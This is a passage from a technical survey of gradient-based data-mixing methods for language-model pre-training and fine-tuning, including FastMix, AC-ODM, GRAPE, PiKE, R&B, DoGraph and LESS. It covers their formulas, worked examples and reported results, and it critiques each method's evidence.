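With three clusters, for instance, an equal blend of $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ is $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$. DGA treats each distribution as one source, draws a batch from it and measures that batch's alignment with the target. Each update needs 24 gradients regardless of the number of clusters, so updating every 100 steps multiplies training compute by 1.24. But DGA cannot raise the weight of one useful cluster without also raising the weights of the others that share its distributions.

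They tested the blends with MMLU as the target, using either about 7,100 of its questions or only 285. The table gives the loss on separate MMLU questions and the average loss on the 22 parts of the Pile, for models with 125 million parameters.

| Mixture | MMLU, 7,100 examples | Pile, 7,100 examples | MMLU, 285 examples | Pile, 285 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 3.56 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.27 |
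| Importance sampling, 4,096 clusters | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 3.16 |
| Importance sampling, 262,000 clusters | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| DGA, 64 clusters | 3.31 | 3.10 | 3.46 | 3.19 |
| DGA blend, 4,096 clusters | 3.33 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.14 |
| DGA blend, 262,000 clusters | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |

The blends reached a lower MMLU loss than importance sampling when target examples were scarce, but not when there were thousands. With 285 examples, DGA first raised the weight of MMLU's own distribution, then lowered it as the model used up the few clusters in it. The distributions that gained weight included philosophy papers, court opinions and mathematics.

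The blends had a lower Pile loss in both cases, but this comparison favours them because they combine distributions from the same 22 parts of the Pile on which the average loss is measured, while importance sampling used only MMLU examples. A comparison with an equal, fixed blend of the 23 distributions would show how much the gradients add, but Fan, Grangier and Ablin do not report one.

DGA did not improve MMLU accuracy over importance sampling. With 262,000 clusters and 7,100 target examples, models of 750 million parameters answered 28.0% of the questions correctly with DGA, 28.4% with importance sampling, and 26.1% with proportional sampling. Guessing would give 25%. The 0.4-point gap between DGA and importance sampling is smaller than the sampling error on about 7,000 questions, and accuracy this close to guessing is a poor test of which mixture models learn more from.

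### FastMix: differentiating the loss after one step

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, return to a proxy model. FastMix changes the weights while one small proxy trains, then uses the final weights as a fixed mixture for the large model. As in DoGE, the proxy draws equally from all sources, and the weights scale their losses. Because the weights are now ordinary factors in the training loss, calculus gives the effect of each on the target loss after the next step:

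$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{t+1})}{\partial \alpha_j} = -\eta\, \big\langle \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{t+1}),\, \nabla L_j(\theta_t) \big\rangle$$

The right-hand side is a gradient alignment, except that the target gradient is taken at the parameters after the step. For plain gradient descent, the formula is exact rather than a Taylor approximation, so it can show when a step is too long. In the earlier one-parameter example, a step with a learning rate of 1/3 lands exactly on the target's minimum, where the target gradient is zero. The formula therefore correctly gives no benefit for a longer step, although the inner product at the starting point was 30. FastMix still measures the effect of only one step. Tan and colleagues avoid longer horizons because they take too much memory or require unstable approximations, and they acknowledge that the method is somewhat greedy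 and sensitive to noise.

The FastMix experiments used 17 parts of the Pile, with the loss on the Pile's general web text as the target. Each method chose a mixture using small proxies, such as models with a million parameters, and that mixture was then used to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens.

| Method | Proxy models | Search time (GPU-hours) | Average over 14 benchmarks |
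|---|---|---|---|
| FastMix | 1 | 1.3 | 48.2 |
| CLIMB | 64 | 71.9 | 47.5 |
| RegMix | 512 | 720.5 | 47.2 |

RegMix trains its proxies on different mixtures and fits a formula that predicts performance from the mixture weights. CLIMB narrows the search in rounds. All three methods took between 1.1 and 1.4 GPU-hours per proxy, so the speed-up comes almost entirely from training one proxy instead of many. The 0.7-point gain over CLIMB is small, but the results show more firmly that a single proxy run produced a mixture about as good as those from hundreds of runs.

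The saving matters more when proxies have to be large. For fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Tan and colleagues used proxies of about 1.5 billion parameters. FastMix took 2.2 GPU-hours and averaged 65.4 on four benchmarks, while CLIMB took 117.4 GPU-hours and averaged 59.9.

Tan and colleagues, several of whom work at Tencent, are unusually frank about what went wrong on industrial data:

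- Proxies with fewer than 500 million parameters often gave noisy weights. This casts some doubt on their own pre-training experiment, whose proxies were far smaller.
- The penalty they added to stop the weights collapsing onto a few sources did little. A strict limit on repetition, such as three times a source's original size, worked better.
- Pre-training sequences are long and target examples are often short, which made their gradients differ so much that FastMix failed. Joining several target examples into one long sequence fixed the problem.

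### A loss weight is not quite a sampling share

FastMix learns loss weights on the proxy and then uses them as sampling shares for the large model. Loss weights and sampling shares have the same average effect on a gradient-descent step, but they differ in how much text from each source the model trains on and, as with DoGE's proxy, in how noisy the step is. Doubling a source's loss weight makes the variance of its contribution to the step twice as large as doubling its sampling share would.

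In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing loss weights and changing sampling shares produce different results, and not in the direction that noise alone would suggest. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for each token of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. MMLU accuracy also rose, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Across the ratios they tried, changing the loss weights gave combinations of the two scores that changing the sampling shares did not. The best proportions for loss weights may therefore not be the best for sampling shares.

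Li and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that does not use gradient alignment. It gives each source a loss weight inversely proportional to the square root of its recent loss. The relative weight of mathematics settled at about 2.3. The final scores (32.2% on MMLU and 39.8% on GSM8K) were close to those from the fixed weight of 2. In this case, updating the weights during training mainly saved the developer from searching for a good constant.

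### AC-ODM: a controller rewarded for agreement

*AC-ODM* (Ma, Dang and Liao, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) uses reinforcement learning to set the mixture. A small neural network, the actor, outputs the sampling weights based on the current state of training. Its inputs include the loss on each source, how much that loss has just changed, and how many examples the model has seen. A second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from using those weights, with later rewards counting for less. The actor learns to output weights with a high estimated reward.

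The reward for source $j$ is based on its alignment with all the others:

$$W_j = \Big\langle \nabla L_j,\, \sum_{i \neq j} \nabla L_i \Big\rangle$$

This is DoGE's score without the squared gradient length. In the earlier example with gradients $(3, 4)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(6, -12)$, the DoGE scores were 19, 37 and 138. Without the squared lengths they are −6, 12 and −42, so the third source, which harms both others, drops from first to last. But a source unrelated to the rest can score near zero even if the model still has much to learn from it. AC-ODM divides each alignment by the source's recent sampling probability before averaging it over time, which helps to keep rarely sampled sources in the mixture.

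Because the critic accounts for future rewards, the controller can in principle accept a worse mixture now for a better one later, which DGA and FastMix cannot do. However, each reward measures alignment at a single step, and the sum of these rewards does not equal the total reduction in loss. Inner products also grow with the size of the gradients, so a controller could in principle increase its reward by slowing the model's learning, which would keep the gradients large.

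Ma and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of the Pile. They compared against an earlier online method that favours sources with high loss, and counted the steps needed to match that method's final perplexity. The controller can learn alongside the large model or on a smaller proxy model first.

| Setting | Steps of the large model | Speed-up, including any proxy run |
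|---|---|---|
| Earlier online method | 41,667 | 1.00× |
| AC-ODM, no proxy | 28,356 | 1.46× |
| AC-ODM, 160-million-parameter proxy | 12,500 | 2.08× |
| AC-ODM, 410-million-parameter proxy | 12,010 | 1.47× |

The largest proxy cut the large model's training steps by 71%, but training the proxy used up most of the saving. Using this proxy would be worthwhile only if the developer reused the controller or trained a much larger model. Without a proxy, AC-ODM added only 0.4% to the time per step and 2% to memory, partly because it computes alignments from just three blocks of the network.

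Some of the other gains are hard to believe. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the model with the 410-million-parameter proxy solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 14.1% for one trained on the Pile's original weights, even though AC-ODM reduced the weight of GitHub. On SlimPajama, AC-ODM's perplexity was 16.5% lower than with uniform weights, while DoGE's improvement on its largest model was 4.4%. The advantage over uniform weights should shrink as training continues, yet AC-ODM's model trained on about 50 tokens per parameter and DoGE's on two. These figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

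Ma and colleagues also did not try a different reward with the same controller, so their results cannot show how much of the gain comes from gradient alignment. They did not separate the benefit of changing the weights from the benefit of finding good ones either. The weights settled after about 15,000 of the 41,667 steps, and a model trained throughout on their average would have been the natural control. The closest comparison is with RegMix's fixed mixture. After about 25 billion tokens, AC-ODM without a proxy had a perplexity of 13.3 and RegMix had 14.5, but the two methods also favour different sources.

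## Several targets and the choice of source boundaries

The methods so far compare each source with a single target gradient and take the division of the corpus into sources as given. Both simplifications affect which sources gain weight. When developers care about several tasks, averaging the task gradients can let one task with a large gradient dominate. Sources are usually defined by where the text came from, which does not reliably predict how training on it changes a model.

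### GRAPE: more weight for the slowest target

*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) adjusts two sets of weights during training so that no target falls far behind. The source weights $\alpha$ are the mixture weights, as before. The target weights $z$ also sum to one and determine how much each target counts.

GRAPE measures a target's progress by the share of its loss that one training step removes. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of source $k$ and $d = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$ for the combined gradient. To first order, the share is

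$$\frac{L_n(\theta) - L_n(\theta_{\text{new}})}{L_n(\theta)} \approx \eta\, \frac{\langle \nabla L_n, d \rangle}{L_n} = \eta\, \langle \nabla \log L_n,\, d \rangle$$

The method looks for source weights that maximise the progress of the slowest target. Penalties like DoGE's keep both sets of weights close to their previous values, which leads to two multiplicative updates:

$$z_n \propto z_n^{\text{old}} \exp\Big(-\frac{\eta}{\mu_z} \langle \nabla \log L_n,\, d \rangle\Big), \qquad \alpha_k \propto \alpha_k^{\text{old}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu_\alpha} \Big\langle g_k,\, \sum_n z_n \nabla \log L_n \Big\rangle\Big)$$

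Because of the minus sign, a target gains weight if its normalised gradient agrees less with the combined gradient than the other targets' gradients do. Sources that help the heavily weighted targets then gain weight.

Suppose two targets have normalised gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and sources A and B have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. With equal source weights, the combined gradient is $(1, 0.5)$, so the first target improves twice as fast. If $\eta/\mu_z = 2$, the target weights move from 0.5 each to 0.27 and 0.73. If $\eta/\mu_\alpha = 1$, the weight of source B then rises from 0.5 to 0.55. With equal target weights, B's weight would have dropped to 0.38, because A has the longer gradient.

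The logarithm makes targets with different losses comparable. If a step lowers the loss on a hard target from 4.0 to 3.8 and on an easy one from 1.0 to 0.9, the hard target's loss falls more in absolute terms but less in relative terms (5% against 10%). A rule that used absolute falls would treat the easy target as the slow one. In practice the choice mattered little. Over 12 sets of targets, the average loss was 3.54 with the logarithm and 3.55 without it, and the version without it did better on four of the sets.

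Relative progress can also be a poor guide to weighting targets, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the loss on a target is 4.0 and can never go below 3.9, it can fall by at most 2.5%, so GRAPE will keep raising that target's weight with little to gain. The same happens when no source in the corpus helps a target. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi found that the target weights for their 700-million-parameter model concentrated on a single difficult task late in training, while those for a 125-million-parameter model were spread more evenly.

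The GRAPE experiments used six multiple-choice reasoning tasks as targets and two corpora, SlimPajama, which has seven sources, and ClimbLab, which has 20 clusters of text on similar topics. The middle row of the table shows a version of DoGE that updates the source weights during the main run and gives all six targets equal weight, so comparing it with GRAPE mainly shows the effect of GRAPE's target weights.

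| Mean accuracy (%) | ClimbLab, 125M | ClimbLab, 700M | SlimPajama, 125M | SlimPajama, 700M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 40.9 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| DoGE, equal target weights | 42.5 | 48.7 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| GRAPE | 44.2 | 49.6 | 37.7 | 42.9 |

The target weights added between 0.3 and 1.7 points. On ClimbLab, the larger GRAPE model beat the uniform baseline on all six tasks, although by only 0.01 points on one of them, and the larger DoGE model beat it on three. The losses give clearer evidence that GRAPE does what it is meant to do. For the small SlimPajama models, the loss on the worst target was 4.92 with uniform weights, 4.51 with DoGE and 4.19 with GRAPE. With seven sources, six targets and updates every 100 steps, GRAPE adds about 15% to the gradient computation, roughly twice what the source weights alone would add.

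GRAPE also had a lower loss than DoGE and the uniform baseline on all eight target languages when it mixed Wikipedia text from six widely spoken languages. Ukrainian and Romanian had high target weights early in training, and the source weights of Russian and Italian rose with them. Turkish, which has no close relative among the six source languages, kept a high target weight throughout.

In the small ClimbLab models, Fan, Glarou and Jaggi also tried removing the conflicting parts of the target gradients before averaging them. Accuracy dropped from 42.5% to 41.9%, possibly because the gradients contained little conflict to remove.

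### PiKE: how often do large sources conflict?

*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured gradient alignment between sources while training two models: a 1-billion-parameter model on web text in six languages, and a 750-million-parameter model on the six English sources of the GLaM dataset (filtered web pages, Wikipedia, conversations, forums, books and news). The cosine similarities started high and declined during training. Between languages they seldom dropped below −0.1, and closely related pairs such as English and German stayed well aligned. Between the English sources they were mostly positive.

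Noise pulls a measured cosine towards zero, so the true conflicts may have been somewhat stronger than −0.1. On average, though, noise does not turn negative products into positive ones. The choice of sources is a bigger limitation, because all six English sources are mainly ordinary prose and the result does not show how code or mathematics would interact with them.

PiKE uses the rarity of conflict to avoid computing inner products between sources. Assume that for every pair of sources

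$$\langle \nabla L_j, \nabla L_k \rangle \ge -c\,\big(\lVert \nabla L_j \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2\big)$$

A cosine that never drops below −0.1 guarantees this with $c = 0.05$. Let $b$ be the batch size, $\sigma_k^2$ the per-example gradient variance of source $k$, and $M$ a cap on how sharply the total loss $L$ can curve. Then the expected loss after one step satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta_{\text{new}}) \le L(\theta) - \eta\beta \sum_k \alpha_k \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2 + \frac{M\eta^2}{2b} \sum_k \alpha_k \sigma_k^2 + \frac{M\eta^2\gamma}{2} \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2$$

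The first sum is the guaranteed progress. The second is a penalty for noisy gradients, and the third is a penalty for curvature, which discourages putting all the weight on one source. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stand in for the inner products between sources. Stronger conflict lowers $\beta$, and stronger alignment raises $\gamma$ because aligned gradients add up to a longer step. Li, Deng and colleagues describe the bound as nearly tight.

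Minimising the right-hand side gives more weight to sources with long gradients and low variance. In practice, PiKE re-estimates both quantities every 1,000 steps and applies a simpler rule, with two constants that the developer tunes:

$$\alpha_k \propto \alpha_k^{\text{old}} \exp\Big(\zeta_1 \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2 - \frac{\zeta_2}{2b}\, \sigma_k^2\Big)$$

AC-ODM drops the squared gradient length from DoGE's score, while PiKE keeps only that length and subtracts a penalty for noise. With the earlier gradients $(3, 4)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(6, -12)$ and equal noise, PiKE would favour the third source even though it harms the other two. However, PiKE assumes low conflict between gradients, which excludes this case because the third gradient's cosine with the first is −0.45.

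The bound also applies only when no source's weight is too small. It requires $c < 1/(K - 2 + 1/\alpha_k)$ for each of the $K$ sources. With six sources and $c = 0.05$, this holds only while every source has more than 6.25% of the weight, and the rule does not ensure that the weights stay above that level.

PiKE's results do not fit its derivation well. Li, Deng and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on English, Hindi and German. The table gives the perplexity on each language and the mean accuracy across the three languages on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

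| Mixture | English | Hindi | German | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 | 27.5% |
| PiKE | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 | 28.7% |
| Fair-PiKE | 10.14 | 4.93 | 9.49 | 28.9% |

PiKE improved English but worsened the other two languages. The mean loss, calculated from the perplexities, rose by 0.14, although PiKE is designed to lower it as fast as possible. Fair-PiKE, which gives extra weight to languages with a high loss, nearly removed this gap. On the English sources, PiKE's average perplexity was 13.22, worse than the 12.77 from equal weights, but mean accuracy on four tests rose from 46.4% to 47.6%. Starting from weights that GLaM's developers had tuned raised accuracy to 48.1%. Li, Deng and colleagues take the disagreement between perplexity and accuracy as a sign that perplexity alone is unreliable. They may be right, but PiKE's derivation is entirely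 about loss, so accuracy gains cannot support it.

### What remains for alignment to decide

If nearly all inner products are positive or close to zero, their signs are of little use for setting the weights, which then depend on the products' magnitudes.

When the target is all the sources together, gradient length can easily decide which source scores highest. Suppose seven sources have gradients of length 1. A source at right angles to all the others scores 1, and a source with a cosine of 0.1 to each of the others scores $1 + 6 \times 0.1 = 1.6$. If the first source's gradient were twice as long, its score would be 4. In such a case, the scores mostly reflect the diagonal of the alignment matrix, which is affected by noise and unpredictable text.

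A target outside the corpus has no diagonal term, so alignment can still help choose between sources. For example, gradient inner products of 5, 3 and 0.2 rank three sources even though all are positive.

However, a cosine near zero can result from effects that cancel out. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports this for a language model trained by reinforcement learning on several kinds of task. The cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero over the whole model, but individual modules showed consistent conflict or consistent agreement. Averaging over examples can also hide conflict. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) cites research that attributes slow progress in language-model training to conflicts between the gradients of single examples, where lowering the loss on some raises it on others. PiKE's measurements compare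 averages over whole sources, so they do not contradict this.

### Opposing groups inside one source

A source's gradient is the average over everything in it. If the source consists of groups $c$ with shares $q_c$, its score is the same average of the group scores:

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{source}}, \nabla L_{\text{target}} \rangle = \sum_c q_c\, \langle \nabla L_c, \nabla L_{\text{target}} \rangle$$

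Suppose that a forum corpus contains programming questions with gradient $(2, 1)$ and cooking questions with gradient $(-2, 1)$, and that the target is code with gradient $(1, 0)$. A step on the programming questions lowers the target loss, and a step on the cooking questions raises it. The score of the whole corpus depends on how much of each it contains:

| Share of programming questions | Average gradient | Inner product with the target |
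|---|---|---|
| 25% | $(-1, 1)$ | −1 |
| 50% | $(0, 1)$ | 0 |
| 75% | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |

In the 50% version, the forum's score of zero suggests it is irrelevant to code, although half of it has a score of 2. If the forum were split, that half could be given more weight. If the gradients are exact, splitting a source never lowers the best available one-step score, because an average cannot exceed its largest part.

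Source boundaries also change gradient lengths. Both groups have a squared length of 5, but their equal-weight average has a squared length of 1. A rule that gives more weight to long gradients therefore gives less to a varied source, because the gradients of its parts partly cancel.

Splitting the data too finely causes the opposite problem, because two sources can then contain nearly the same text. C4, for example, is a filtered selection from Common Crawl. *LLMSurgeon* (2026), which estimates the mixture a language model was trained on, reached 95.1% accuracy on LLaMA's mixture when C4 and Common Crawl were merged, but only 42.4% when they were separate, because its classifier could not tell them apart. Source boundaries also change the uniform baseline that every method has to beat. For SlimPajama, merging C4 and Common Crawl would lower the share of web text under that baseline from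 28.6% to 16.7%.

### R&B: regrouping text by meaning

R&B, by Ge and colleagues, chooses the source boundaries before setting the weights. It first embeds each example, groups the examples into clusters and discards the original labels. It then trains on these clusters and adjusts their weights after each round of training steps.

A good group, in their analysis, contains examples that all have about the same alignment with the target. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores that differ by $\delta$, and no example's score is further than $r_1$ or $r_2$ from its group's average. Swapping examples between the groups can then raise the better group's score by at most

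$$\max\Big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2 - \delta)\Big)$$

With average scores of 5 and 2, no swap helps if the spreads are 1, but swapping could add up to 2.5 if the spreads are 4. If examples were assigned to groups at random, every group would have the same expected gradient, and no choice of weights should beat the uniform baseline.

Calculating every example's gradient would take too much compute, so Ge and colleagues assume that texts with similar embeddings have similar gradients. They choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares an example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This score tracked the final loss on three of four datasets, so a developer may be able to choose the number of clusters without training a model for each option. The loss was lowest at an intermediate number of clusters on three of the four datasets.

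To set the weights, R&B multiplies the alignment matrix $G$ by $p$, the shares of the groups in the evaluation data:

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\Big(\lambda\, \frac{G\,p}{\lVert G\,p \rVert}\Big)$$

The softmax function exponentiates each entry and rescales the results to sum to one, and $\lambda$ controls how far the weights can move from uniform. DoGE adds up scores over the whole run, but R&B starts over each round, so a group's high early scores do not carry over to later rounds. R&B needs no target gradients, but the target must consist of the same groups as the training data. It could not run on the original categories of one dataset because the test categories did not appear in the training data.

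Ge and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models for 2,000 steps on instruction data, which pairs requests with answers. Sup-NatInst has 285,000 examples and Dolly has 15,000. The table separates the effect of the new groups from that of the weights.

| Evaluation loss | Sup-NatInst, 38 original groups | Sup-NatInst, 30 new groups | Dolly, 8 original groups | Dolly, 7 new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
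| Uniform baseline | 2.591 | 2.454 | 2.788 | 2.761 |
| DGA | 2.591 | 2.453 | 2.787 | 2.761 |
| R&B's weights | 2.520 | 2.381 | 2.783 | 2.765 |

On Sup-NatInst, regrouping lowered the loss by 0.137, and R&B's weights lowered it by a further 0.073. On Dolly, regrouping accounted for the entire gain, and R&B's weights made the result slightly worse. In an experiment on mathematical reasoning, regrouping 54 sources into 10 clusters lowered the loss from 0.752 to 0.745, and adjusting the weights gave no further improvement.

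Under the uniform baseline, regrouping changes how often the model sees each text, because a small cluster of unusual examples gets the same share as a large cluster of common ones. With proportional sampling, regrouping would not change training at all. The new groups therefore produced a better mixture even without gradient alignment, and a good set of fixed weights for the old groups might have given part of the same gain.

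Longer training also narrowed the differences. After 40,000 steps on Dolly's original categories, R&B reached a loss of 2.723 and the uniform baseline 2.733.

R&B's clearest advantage is how little computation it adds. On Sup-NatInst, it added 0.009% to the computation of ordinary training, compared with 1.7% for DGA, 596% for Skill-It and 1,337% for Aioli. Skill-It and Aioli repeatedly evaluate the model on every group. These figures overstate the computation the other methods need, because Ge and colleagues usually ran them on the full evaluation set. DGA, for example, normally needs only one batch from the target. R&B would still use less computation, because it needs no extra gradients.

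### How fine should the groups be?

Evidence from pre-training also favours grouping data by meaning rather than by source. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, Topic Over Source, in which topic groups produced better models than source groups with the same mixing method and training budget. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi found that the benefit of reweighting was clearer on ClimbLab's topic clusters than on SlimPajama's sources, but ClimbLab's text is also of higher quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grouping.

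Recent work often divides web text by topic. *Olmix* (2026) uses 24 topics, and *LinMix* (2026) compares 24 topics with 288 combinations of topic and format, such as academic writing about science. *HERMES* (Qiao, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives each document a code that starts with a broad group and becomes more specific, with up to about 130,000 groups. A developer can make the groups broader or narrower by reading less or more of the code, without relabelling the corpus.

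Finer groups allow more precise weights but leave fewer examples for each gradient. A batch of 512 sequences, the size used in *Olmix*, averages about 21 sequences per topic with 24 equally weighted topics, but fewer than two per group with 288 groups. When many scores are noisy, the highest is likely to belong to a group whose sampled examples happened to raise its score. Methods that draw a separate batch from every group avoid this shortage but must compute more gradients, which is why DGA had to blend distributions when it used hundreds of thousands of clusters.

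### DoGraph: finding groups in the gradients

Embeddings are only a stand-in for gradients. DoGraph, from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, forms its groups from the gradients themselves and repeats the grouping as training proceeds:

1. Compute the gradient of each example and compress it to 5,000 numbers by random projection.
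2. Cluster the compressed gradients into 11 groups.
3. Average the gradients in each group and choose weights for the averages.
4. Move the model's parameters against the weighted sum.

Early in training, gradients from different SlimPajama sources formed separate clusters. Later the clusters overlapped, which Xu and colleagues interpret as the model no longer distinguishing the sources in the way people do. This result and PiKE's finding that sources become less aligned over time can both be true. Suppose two sources start with average gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and single examples stay within 0.1 of these averages. The clusters are clearly separate, but the cosine between the averages is 0.98. If the averages later shrink to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$ while examples scatter by 3, the clusters overlap, but the cosine drops to zero. Sources whose examples overlap therefore do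 not necessarily have the same effect on the model.

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of setting the weights. The best one minimises

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j w_j \bar g_j \Big\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j w_j \sigma_j^2$$

where $\bar g_j$ is a group's average gradient, $\sigma_j^2$ measures how much gradients vary within the group, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that variation. The first term looks odd, since it makes the combined gradient as short as possible. But the shortest combination is one that serves every group. For gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and no penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The combined gradient is $(0.3, 0.9)$, and its inner product with each group's gradient is 0.9, so a small step helps both equally. The group with the longer gradient gets less weight, the reverse of what DoGE would do.

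This objective reached 3.09 on SlimPajama, against 3.15 for an objective that rewards cosine similarity with the combined gradient. The other two objectives reached 3.24 and 3.31. Uniform weights gave 4.13, DoGE 3.31, and a method that weights individual examples by their loss 3.10. Xu and colleagues call these figures perplexities, but they are probably losses, because they are far below the 15.8 that DoGE's larger model reached on the same corpus. The 0.01 advantage over the loss-based method is negligible either way. Mean accuracy on nine benchmarks was 37.9% for DoGraph, 37.2% for the loss-based method and 35.4% for uniform weights. DoGraph took 4.5% longer to train than RegMix.

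These results do not show that gradient groups are better than sources. Xu and colleagues do not report DoGraph's weighting rule on the seven original sources, and the choice of rule changed results by much more than the gap between DoGraph and its best competitor. Results were best with 11 groups and worse with fewer or more. The groups may also be very noisy, because they come from clustering a minibatch of 48 examples, which leaves about four per group. Because the same gradients determine the groups and their averages, chance differences between examples can look like real differences between groups. Clustering on gradients from one half of each example's text and averaging gradients from the other half would reduce this problem.

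### What boundaries mean for claims about transfer

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a domain is not a built-in property of a piece of text, so a claim such as "StackExchange helps code" is about a particular collection of StackExchange pages. DoGE gave StackExchange most of the weight when GitHub was the target, but a version of StackExchange with more cooking questions and fewer programming questions could have received much less. Transfer measured with full training runs also depends on what each source contains, because those runs compare whole sources too.

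A source's weight also depends on how the other sources are divided. If a developer splits CommonCrawl into topics and one of them is programming, some of StackExchange's weight may shift to that topic, even though StackExchange's text and its inner product with GitHub stay the same.

To test whether a source's average is a fair summary, a developer can divide the source by topic and score each part against the target. Dividing the same source at random into parts of equal sizes shows how much the scores differ through noise alone. If the topic scores vary no more than the random ones, the average loses little information for that target. If some topics reliably score above zero and others below, the claim should name the topics, because the sign of the whole source's score depends on their proportions.

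## How the optimiser changes which sources look helpful

Adam and Muon rescale each gradient, so their steps can point in a very different direction from the gradient. A source that conflicts with the target under plain gradient descent may therefore help it under Adam, or the other way round.

### The preconditioned score

Let the preconditioner $P$ stand for the optimiser's rescaling, so that a step on source $j$ moves the parameters by $-\eta P \nabla L_j$. Jung and colleagues write the fine-tuning step in the same form. Putting this move into the first-order estimate gives

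$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{target}},\, P\,\nabla L_j \rangle$$

The target gradient stays raw, because it describes how the target loss responds to a move, regardless of which optimiser made the move.

For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (the momentum) and another of their squares, $v$. It divides the first by the square root of the second. If both averages are fixed before the step, the old momentum adds the same amount to every source's step and cannot change the ranking. The same is true of weight decay, a slight shrinking of all parameters in the variant AdamW. The part that depends on the source is

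$$s_j = \sum_i \frac{(\nabla L_{\text{target}})_i\, (\nabla L_j)_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $i$ runs over the parameters and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the target gradient is $(1, -0.5)$ and the source gradient is $(1, 3)$. Their inner product is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, a gradient conflict. Suppose also that recent gradients had a typical size of 1 for the first parameter and 10 for the second, so Adam divides by $(1, 10)$. The source's step becomes proportional to $(1, 0.3)$, and its inner product with the target gradient is $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$. The source would raise the target loss under plain gradient descent but lower it under Adam, because all the harm comes through the second parameter, which Adam moves only a tenth as far.

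The corrected alignment matrix is still symmetric because swapping source and target leaves every term of the sum unchanged. At a single step, therefore, Adam's rescaling cannot explain why transfer between two languages is often stronger in one direction.

The score also treats $v$ as fixed, but the source's own gradient changes it. Suppose $v$ is 100 for some parameter and each new squared gradient has a 5% weight in the running average. A source gradient of 100 raises $v$ to $0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 595$, so Adam divides by $\sqrt{595} \approx 24.4$ instead of 10. The score overstates that parameter's move by a factor of 2.4. The error is small for gradients of ordinary size.

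### Adam corrections for fine-tuning data

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses an Adam correction to choose fine-tuning examples for a target task. It first fine-tunes a model on a random 5% of the data for four passes, which supplies checkpoints and Adam's running averages. At each checkpoint, it computes the update Adam would make from each candidate example and compares it with the gradient of a few target examples. It then adds up each candidate's scores across checkpoints and trains on the 5% with the highest totals. This often worked better than training on all of the roughly 270,000 examples.

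LESS uses cosine similarity because the loss is averaged over tokens, which tends to give short answers larger gradients. With the plain inner product, LESS picked too many short answers and performed markedly worse. However, cosine similarity lets momentum affect the ranking, which the inner product does not. Momentum contributes the same amount to every candidate's inner product, but cosine similarity divides that amount by the length of the update, which varies between candidates.

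*GIST* (2026) argues that dividing each parameter's gradient by its own number treats the parameters as independent. That assumption fails in LoRA, the fine-tuning technique that LESS uses. LoRA trains pairs of small matrices and adds their product to the model's frozen weights, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether accounting for the optimiser improves predictions. They left one example out of a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and measured the change in loss on a validation example. For models trained with AdamW, they compared the measured changes with the predictions of two formulas, one that assumes plain gradient descent and one that tracks AdamW's running averages.

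| Model and data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, plain formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

This is good evidence that ignoring the optimiser loses information. It does not directly validate the one-step score, because both formulas follow an example's effect through the rest of the run, and the AdamW version also tracks how the example changes $v$.

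### OPUS: choosing text within each batch

OPUS, by Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, applies the correction during pre-training. At every step it draws a set of candidate sequences, scores them and trains on half. It uses ghost inner products and, optionally, random projection to keep the cost down. Its score has two parts:

$$U_z = \eta\,\langle P g_z,\, g_{\text{target}} \rangle - \eta^2\, \Big\langle P g_z,\, \sum_{y \in \text{chosen}} P g_y \Big\rangle$$

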